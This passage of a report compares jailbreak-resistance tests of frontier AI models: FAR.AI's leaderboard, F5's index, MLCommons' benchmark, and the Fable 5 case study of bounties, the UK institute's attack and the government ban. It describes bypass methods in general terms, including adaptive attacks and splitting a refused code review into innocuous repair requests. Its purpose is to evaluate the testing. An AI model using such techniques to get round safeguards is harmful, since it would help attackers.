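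The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which someone starting from nothing would have to build first. But FAR.AI got the same ranking when it estimated costs in other ways. For Grok and Gemini, random attacks also found nearly the same weakest areas as expert attacks, which suggests that developers can use cheap automated testing to decide where to look for weaknesses.

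The launch post describes the conditions as identical for all four models, which is nearly true. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a lower limit on answer length. In the first round, it also tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting. Models usually get easier to jailbreak when they reason less, so that setting can't explain why those two did best.

### The grader and the biology result

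An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers. FAR.AI staff checked its grading by labelling 600 answers by hand. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology, so FAR.AI's totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

The grader's misses matter most for the models for which no universal jailbreaks were found. If a biology jailbreak worked on every goal but the grader missed a third of the successes, the jailbreak would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Jailbreaks can still reach the threshold, since the red-teamer's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. But finding none is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed 11.4% of successes.

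Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's mistakes don't affect the comparison between models. Its miss rates were indeed similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The hand-labelled sample provides much less evidence about miss rates for Claude and GPT models, because attacks on them rarely succeeded, leaving few successes for the grader to miss. But only a very high miss rate could hide hundreds of jailbreaks, so the gap between the top two models and the bottom two is almost certainly real.

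FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Researchers at ETH Zurich had found that jailbreaking can reduce a model's accuracy, by as much as 92% in one test. A later study by Anthropic researchers found that this effect almost disappears in newer models. If the Anthropic study is right, a customer can't count on a jailbroken model being too inaccurate to help an attacker.

Grok 4.5's results also differ sharply by type of harm. The red-teamer's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for it in biology, but many in the other four areas. xAI could truthfully advertise that an outside tester had found no universal biology jailbreak, and a buyer might conclude that the model was secure overall. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, suggests that developers worked on biology first because their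 voluntary commitments concentrated on it. Safe and dangerous requests are also easier to separate in biology than in chemistry, where harmful and legitimate manufacturing overlap.

### Why FAR.AI calls it a minimum

FAR.AI turned the test into what it calls a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model that fails can be broken with widely available techniques that other developers already block, using defences they have described publicly. Passing is much less informative, because the standard leaves out many jailbreaks and types of harm and tests only ordinary chat, not agents that can use tools.

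FAR.AI's test used only attacks that were fixed in advance. Its largest omission is adaptive attacks, which learn from the model's replies and are the kind that broke the 12 defences in 2025. Timm and colleagues left them out because they would have cost too much to run on so many combinations and goals, but they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. Gleave said in the podcast that a determined expert might need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. That is a much higher barrier than $58, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could overcome it.

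Another automated study shows that adapting an attack can make it more successful, even against a model that passed FAR.AI's test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that its best method, which tries many versions of an attack and develops the promising ones, succeeded on 5.0% of harmful requests against Fable 5, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's because they count single harmful answers, not universal jailbreaks.

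Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 came mostly from declining to reply. Fable 5 answered 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of attempts, and the attack succeeded slightly more often on those, at 12.1%. Refusing to answer does protect against attacks, but it also causes false alarms for customers. Gleave said that when he asked how sake is fermented, Fable 5 sent the question to a weaker model because it classified it as biology. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure such false alarms.

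### FAR.AI's money and its work for developers

FAR.AI depends mainly on philanthropy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main backers in 2025 as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the AI Safety Fund. Three of the four developers on the leaderboard therefore have an indirect link to FAR.AI's funding. Google's model did badly despite this link.

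FAR.AI also does paid work for developers. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps income from commercial AI developers at 10% of its revenue. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements about unreleased models, but it says it will never give up its right to comment on public ones. It also promises to disclose when paid work has informed a publication. The leaderboard report thanks only the two companies that supplied expert reviewers, which suggests no developer paid for it.

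Before the leaderboard existed, FAR.AI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, found serious weaknesses in both and worked with the companies to reduce them. It reported in the newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before release, in time for OpenAI to fix the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic later ranked highest on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

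This could mean that outside testing works, or that OpenAI and Anthropic had seen FAR.AI's style of attack before and prepared for it. In the second case, the leaderboard would overstate how well their models resist other attackers. A second team with different techniques could help tell these explanations apart.

### A security company's ranking

F5, which bought the AI security company CalypsoAI, provides a partial check on vendors' claims through a monthly ranking called the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI). The index scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. F5 tests the most popular models and those its customers use, using a library that grows by more than 10,000 attack prompts a month.

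In August 2026, Fable 5 scored highest, at 98.01, and Grok 4.5 scored lowest, at 45.20. F5 and FAR.AI thus agree on the best and worst models, even though F5 sells security products and FAR.AI is a nonprofit. Both tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had retrained its classifier, so neither result applies to the version launched in June.

They agree less about the models in between, as scores from F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) show.

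| Model | Universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's 1,500 attempts | F5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 98.01 (August) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 89.67 (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 78.47 (July) |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | 45.20 (August) |

FAR.AI found no difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but F5 put GPT-5.5 more than 11 points lower. F5 also ranked it below two models that anyone can download, from NVIDIA and Alibaba. The rankings most likely differ because FAR.AI counts reliable jailbreaks for weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have built their strictest safeguards, while F5 uses a broader mix of attacks. A model with strong weapons safeguards and ordinary protection elsewhere would therefore do better in FAR.AI's ranking.

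The ranking is even harder to interpret for open-weight models, which users can download. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored higher in July than the flagship models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, but Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Someone who downloads a model can alter it to remove its safeguards, and a score for resisting common prompts doesn't measure that risk.

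F5's scores can also change sharply from month to month. Grok 4.3 scored 16.25 in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the July edition of its research notes, and 70.28 in the August edition. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) explains that developers can change filters and hidden instructions without renaming a model, and says the scores are "not permanent safety certifications".

Changes by developers can't fully explain the higher scores. A downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces it, yet Nemotron's score rose from 83.68 in July to 94.65 in August. Scores also rose for the other five models that made the top ten in both months. It is more likely that F5 changed its attacks or its scoring than that four companies improved six models in the same month. A customer can use the ranking to compare models within a month, but a higher score in a later month may not mean that a model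 improved.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked Grok 4.7 third with 93.31 and Fable 5.1 seventh with 92.30. A company that had rejected xAI in August because of Grok 4.5's score would have had to reconsider after two model updates.

### A consortium's benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds shared tests for AI, offers an alternative to rankings from a single organisation. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark measures how often a system gives acceptable answers to ordinary requests on hazardous topics, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and measures again. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap. The same graders judge both rounds, which removes one problem with comparing companies' own figures.

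The gap can be misleading on its own. A system that falls from 99% acceptable answers to 89% has a gap of ten points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five but gives harmful answers far more often. Buyers need to see both rates. The benchmark also uses known attacks, so, like FAR.AI's test, it can expose a weak system but can't show how well a strong one would resist an adaptive attacker. A consortium should be less tempted than a single vendor to choose favourable questions, though this one's members include companies that sell AI systems.

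### Why testers like to announce failures

F5 promoted its rankings alongside two products, AI Guardrails and AI Red Team. A senior product marketing manager co-wrote *The authority trap*, which advises security chiefs to test their AI systems continuously. The advice is sensible, but F5 sells that kind of testing. F5 has no flagship model of its own, so it has little obvious reason to favour Anthropic over xAI, but it does have a reason to portray every model as too risky to use without extra protection.

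F5 also cites outside research to support its index. F5 reported that the models most resistant to a new jailbreak also topped its ranking, and took this as evidence that the score is valid. But F5 had added that jailbreak to its own test suite the same month, so the two results are not fully independent.

Nonprofits' claims need checking too. FAR.AI asked for up to $4 million a year in extra funding in the same newsletter that described flaws in GPT-5 and Opus 4. In its launch post for the leaderboard, it claims that it developed an attack on Grok 4.5 for $58 that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a narrower claim, that $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and according to the podcast's notes, no attack in the study was universal in more than four of the five areas. FAR.AI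 did publish the details readers need to correct the mistake, which many announcements of a broken model leave out.

Jailbreak announcements have the same selection problem as a vendor's best test result. 0DIN could report 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5's first day because it already had a large collection. Suppose a security firm tries 100 of FAR.AI's random combinations on a new model and issues a press release if it finds one universal jailbreak. At the rates FAR.AI measured, the firm would have an 84% chance of finding one on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a 99.8% chance on Grok 4.5. It would probably announce that both were broken, and readers would not learn that Grok was three and a half times as easy to break. Readers need to know how many attacks the firm tried and how well the same attacks worked on other models.

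Readers can rarely check these announcements, because testers have good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers, so at least some qualified people can look for mistakes. Gleave, who argued for much of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, now thinks defenders can win when the task is to stop a model from giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests. His organisation raises money to study weak safeguards, so he has little to gain from saying this, which makes his opinion more credible.

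### What the vendor knew

A vendor whose product fails an outside test may still have advertised it in good faith. The people who built the 12 defences mostly followed common practice when they tested against fixed lists of attacks, and many probably believed their near-zero results. Nasr and colleagues showed that those results were poor evidence of security, but they did not show that anyone had hidden worse results.

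FAR.AI gave developers its unredacted report before publication and sent the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks. From then on, Google and xAI knew about specific universal jailbreaks in products they were selling. That makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, and anyone judging their later claims can take it into account.

Developers who know about a jailbreak do not always regard it as a failure, however. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, some developers treat it as an emergency, while others reply, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." A company that gives the second answer may still sincerely call its model robust.

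## The case of Claude Fable 5, tested by its maker and by others

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a disputed jailbreak took the model off the market for 19 days. Anthropic had published a system card of more than 300 pages, and reporters later reconstructed much of what companies and officials had said privately. Readers can therefore trace one jailbreak-resistance claim from the original tests to the news coverage and see what happened when outsiders challenged it.

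### What testers found before the launch

Fable 5 needed strong safeguards because its underlying model is very good at hacking. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model, without safeguards, wrote a working exploit for a version of Firefox in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On Fable 5, a monitor checks the model's internal activity during every request and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The monitor and classifier together determine whether to block the request. If it is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

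Anthropic gave testers hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that two older models could usually complete, so a failure would probably be due to the safeguards and not to the model's lack of skill. This precaution was sensible because many testers attacked a copy of Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 itself.

| Test | Who ran or paid for it | What testers attacked | Result |
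|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Anthropic, with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Anthropic, with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | No successes in 2,000 submissions |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, with access from Anthropic | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; partial success on longer tasks about two days later |
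| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs and Alice | Anthropic | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Not disclosed | Fable 5 | No harmful answers to single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Anthropic | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed |

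The public bounty's totals work out to about 36 seconds per attempt, so participants must have sent many quick variations, and few can have spent long on any one attack. Anthropic itself listed other limits. Participants couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. The monitor on Opus 4.8 also differed slightly from the one on Fable 5.

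Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5, but checks on participants and a short schedule limited the number of attempts. They found attacking the model so difficult that Anthropic began paying them by the hour to keep them interested.

Anthropic's automated attacker had more freedom than the people in the bounties. It was a version of Opus 4.7 that would help with harmful tasks, and it could rewind and try again over up to 400 turns. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks, a result Anthropic played down because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But Anthropic had chosen the tasks, and it would presumably have counted a score of zero in its favour.

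The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 takes over, so the attacker can still try a model that is much easier to misuse. The safeguards are meant to keep attackers from using the extra skill that Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8, and Anthropic itself concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. A customer who takes "robust safeguards" to mean that the product won't help hackers would be expecting too much.

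The safeguards also take time to react. On one set of exploit-writing tasks, where nobody was trying to evade them, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs likewise found that the classifiers detected an attack once enough of its parts had appeared. Flagging the overall pattern probably reduces false alarms, but it lets the model complete part of an attack before it is flagged.

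### The UK institute's result

The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its staff developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row using software tools. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, and they were still improving the attack when Anthropic launched the model.

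The institute warned readers not to treat the time and effort it spent as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness, or to compare the result directly with its tests of other models. It had worked to a tight schedule and had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. So neither a rival nor Anthropic can cite the few hours spent or the unfinished attack as evidence that Fable 5 is weaker or stronger than other models.

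The unnamed partner's perfect score does not necessarily contradict this result, because the two tests were different. The partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, while the institute developed an attack against the specific system it was testing, as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 defences they broke.

Anthropic had written that it expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". They stopped the institute from completing long tasks, but it still got useful answers on the first day, so whether the classifiers met that standard depends on what holding up means.

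### How the claim lost its caveats

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that an external bounty had found no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing". In the main text, it did not mention the two single-task jailbreaks or say that participants in the public bounty had attacked Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave the unnamed partner's perfect score its own paragraph but covered the institute's findings in a single clause, which said that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

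Anthropic's launch post limited its claim to one kind of task, saying that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning jobs in which the model uses tools over many steps. Concentrating on such tasks makes sense because an attacker who can automate a whole operation is much more dangerous than one who gets a few answers. But the institute already had a technique that worked on short questions about more than one kind of hacking. Without the limit, readers couldn't know that the claim didn't cover this technique.

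Three days later, in its statement on the export controls, Anthropic wrote that no testers had found a universal jailbreak, but it no longer mentioned the institute's progress. Quartz (2026) then reported that the US government, the UK institute and other organisations had tested the models for thousands of hours and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The report was accurate, but a reader would probably have concluded that the institute had made no progress.

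CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* credited the 1,000 hours to internal and external red teams, although Anthropic had given that figure for the bounty alone. On launch day, Axios described Fable 5 as a "safer, general-use" model and noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model this disruptive.

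Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the institute's findings in the institute's own words on launch day. Anyone could have compared them with the launch post, and SC Media did report that two of the hired firms had tested Opus 4.8. But the findings were on page 66 of the system card, and few customers will have read that far.

### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic dismissed the answers as public information or another model's output. That model may have been Opus 4.8, which usually stands in for Fable 5.

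Anthropic also argued that Pliny had only talked the model out of its own refusals, a known weakness of nearly all language models, and had not bypassed the separate classifiers. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

This definition combines whether the attacker got past a safeguard with whether the answer was dangerous. If an attack must meet both conditions to count as a jailbreak, a vendor can report no jailbreaks even though people often get past its safeguards, as long as it judges the answers harmless.

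Anthropic said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Only Anthropic has the records needed to carry out that review. The result is reassuring if the review's methods can detect a successful jailbreak, but an attack that evaded the classifiers might also evade the review.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon's researchers were also testing Fable 5 that week, and they found a way to get it to identify software flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

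On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

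Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company had. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. These accounts may all be partly true, but Anthropic could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was probably the only way to comply that day.

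Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

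### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic retrained the classifier with the government's help and reported that the retrained version blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a variation designed to get past it. Anthropic also didn't say how many attempts it had made.

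If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Anthropic's claim that the answers that got through were vague therefore matters as much as the percentage, but outsiders could not check it.

Anthropic did not say how many extra false alarms the fix caused. It had a baseline for comparison, because it had said at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

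Anthropic also wrote that researchers from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If that is right, the department had restricted a product whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and Anthropic included no test results.

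### What Anthropic and Amazon had at stake

Anthropic argued that Amazon's finding was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

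This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. If a flaw is easy enough for Haiku to find, getting Fable 5 to find it doesn't show whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it has not published a test on harder flaws.

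Anthropic had a great deal to lose. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to list its shares, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic described the finding more fully once the controls were gone. On 12 June it wrote about a few minor flaws that were already known, while the exploit code appeared in its account of 30 June. It may have learned more in between, since it said the government had at first given it only verbal evidence.

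Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells Claude through its cloud business, so the ban cost it money. It also trains competing models and could gain if customers lost confidence in Anthropic. Amazon told Anthropic first, as a responsible researcher would, and Jassy's wider warning about all leading models doesn't look like an attempt to single out a rival.

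Reporters couldn't establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. If the government did ask for the test, Amazon was acting partly as its adviser, and the company's report was less accidental than it first appeared.

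### The government's case

The government's best argument was that Fable 5 differed from other models. An official told Axios that rival products posed less risk because they did not exceed the level of skill that Mythos had reached. On this view, it didn't matter that weaker models could find the same flaws. A partner the government trusted had got past the safeguards within two days of the launch, and those safeguards were all that kept the public from the most capable hacking model on sale. Anthropic had itself warned for months that the model was dangerous.

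But a jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and supplied it only to vetted partners, who didn't need a jailbreak. Other worries probably played a part. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved, and officials suspected one of them of links to China.

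The administration had also been quarrelling with Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the ban. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having used the jailbreak, but it couldn't find out what the evidence was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. These possible motives make it harder to judge from the case how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts.

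### The expert who read the report

Neither Amazon nor the government published the report. Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and helped create bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked for ordinary repairs and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this normal defensive work, not a bypass, and thought Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse for people who protect software.

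Events partly supported her. Anthropic did block the technique, but doing so caused those false alarms, and its looser rules for Fable 5.1 suggest it had come to agree that much of this work should be allowed.

Moussouris knows the subject well and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, so she was criticising a department she advises. Her post doesn't mention a fee from Anthropic. But Anthropic chose her, and no expert who took the government's side published a reading of the same document. Her account also differs from Anthropic's. She describes scripts for testing repairs, while Anthropic describes code for exploiting a flaw. These could be the same thing, since a script may test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw, but nobody without the report can tell.

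Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop reports that they called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with others they used. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is useful evidence about how the models compare in daily work, but it isn't conclusive about what Amazon found. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advertising of Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity.

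### 0DIN's different explanation

0DIN's Hall gave a different immediate cause for the ban, Pliny's viral post, and did not mention Amazon, although Fortune had reported on Jassy's call two days earlier. CyberScoop reported that both Amazon's and Pliny's findings had alarmed the administration, so Pliny's post may have contributed. But Anthropic understood that only one potential jailbreak had been shared with the government, and most of the reporting suggests it was Amazon's.

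Hall's version suited 0DIN, whose scanner the article advertises. If one public jailbreak could bring down a leading product, customers would have more reason to buy a scanner that checks for known jailbreaks.

The figure of 11 is hard to interpret. Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks are in the catalogue, so readers can't calculate a success rate. He also doesn't say what the 11 got the model to produce, and some may have produced rude or mildly inappropriate answers unrelated to hacking. Hall warned that the ban had cut the testing short and that the number would probably rise, so the comparison with earlier Claude models may overstate the improvement.

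### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

By the end of June, people were using "jailbreak" in several ways. The government considered Amazon's finding a jailbreak serious enough to justify a ban, Moussouris thought it wasn't a bypass, and Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak. Anthropic had a good case that the industry needed a common way to rate severity, and it published a draft of one in early July.

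The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the total of its scores for capability gain (help beyond the tools attackers already have), breadth (the range of targets and tasks), ease of weaponization and discoverability.

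*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A prompt that switches off safety behaviour rates as critical, scoring highly for breadth because it works for many kinds of attack and getting full marks for discoverability because anyone can find it online. A database attack that the model could have copied from common tutorials rates 0.

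Amazon's finding, a disputed case, would probably rate 0, the lowest level, even though it led to the withdrawal of two models. Anthropic says every other model it tried could write the same exploit code, so the capability gain would probably be zero. Under the rules, a zero on that measure ends the scoring.

Suppose instead that an official gave the finding one point for capability gain, on the theory that the technique might also work on harder flaws. The other three measures would then count. Breadth would earn some points because the technique worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponization would score low because the researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability would have been zero while Amazon kept the technique confidential, but would have risen once people began describing it publicly. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore change the total rating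 by more than one point.

### A vendor grading its own failures

Anthropic drafted the scale that people may use to judge failures of its own products weeks after one such failure had cut off its access to its customers. It has an obvious interest in a scale that rates that finding 0. Like Anthropic's reply to Pliny, the scale gives more weight to harm than to whether a safeguard failed, so a vendor could have many bypasses and still report that none was severe.

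Anthropic has reasonable answers. It worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it asked academics, governments and the public for criticism. It also barred itself from lowering a computed level, though it can raise one, for example if a jailbreak would take a long time to fix or would be much worse in combination with another. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably have kept the right to lower ratings.

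That rule gives less protection than it appears to, because most of the judgement goes into the four scores. Anthropic can't lower a 3 to a 2 afterwards, but whoever scores the capability gain can make the result 0 from the start. The partners have a conflict of interest too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell Fable 5 and have models of their own, so they would also benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, though Amazon's report suggests that they won't always agree with Anthropic about particular findings.

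Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with CVSS, the security industry's scale for rating software flaws. Because Anthropic published its scoring guide, a researcher who finds a jailbreak can calculate a level and challenge the official one. Others can join the dispute only if they know what the jailbreak did. With Amazon's report still private, they would have to rely on Anthropic's description or Moussouris's.

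### What later tests add

The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claims about hacking. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the version of Fable 5 that returned in July. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which used its own open-source attack software, also found the Fable models hard to misuse for cyberattacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that two kinds of automated attack succeeded in 0.28% of cybersecurity attempts against Fable 5 (four of about 1,450). The rate was 1.17% for Fable 5.1 and 9.24% for Opus 4.8. No request to develop an exploit succeeded against either Fable model.

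Those attacks asked for single answers and didn't give the model long tasks that required tools, so they can't show whether the UK institute would eventually have completed its attack. They do suggest that the institute's quick success with single questions took skill that this automated software lacked.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 outside cybersecurity. Single-attempt attacks that reworded a harmful request persuasively succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, the two kinds of attack together succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. The institute used a different attacking model to test Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's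 recent models.

Anthropic's claim that it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1 is compatible with all of this. The published scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a technique that reliably produced advice on manipulating people would not be rated.

### The cost of reporting a flaw

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem promptly, as security researchers are supposed to do. After Jassy also told the government, Amazon lost a product that it resells, and Anthropic, in which it had invested billions, faced a crisis. Some of its employees joked that Amazon had "snitched". Another reseller that finds a flaw might tell only the developer.

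Developers may also become more cautious. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the ban could discourage them from being open with the government. There is no direct evidence yet that this has happened. Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and opened a programme for researchers to report them. But in September it refused to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which suggests more caution, though nothing public links that refusal to the institute's result on Fable 5.

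The threat of a ban could also help by making developers test harder before launch. That would work best if the penalty depended on how dangerous the jailbreak was. If a minor finding can shut down a product as quickly as a serious one, developers have a reason not to disclose minor findings, and competitors have an incentive to look for them.

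## Safety reports, advertising and the law on unsupported claims

The company that advertises a model's safeguards also writes the system card describing how they failed. A candid card can reduce sales, draw regulators' attention and give anyone who sues the company written proof of what it knew. US advertising law requires sellers to have evidence for factual claims before making them, and newer laws require the largest developers to publish safety reports. These reporting laws mostly concern catastrophes, so of the two, usually only advertising law applies to a company selling an ordinary guardrail product.

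### Who writes the reports

Developers explain more clearly who decides to release a model than who approves the wording of its safety report. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, staff write up a model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews their work, and senior managers decide. Anthropic's policy at that time left the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither document specifies who approves the final text of a system card, so outsiders can't tell whether lawyers or sales staff asked for changes.

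Some researchers do sign their accounts, as Dragan and Popa (2026) did with *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's summary of its safety work on a new model. Named researchers have a reason to resist misleading edits because their own reputations are at stake. Still, people who built a safeguard may overlook its weaknesses even without pressure from sales staff.

### Candour that could hurt the company

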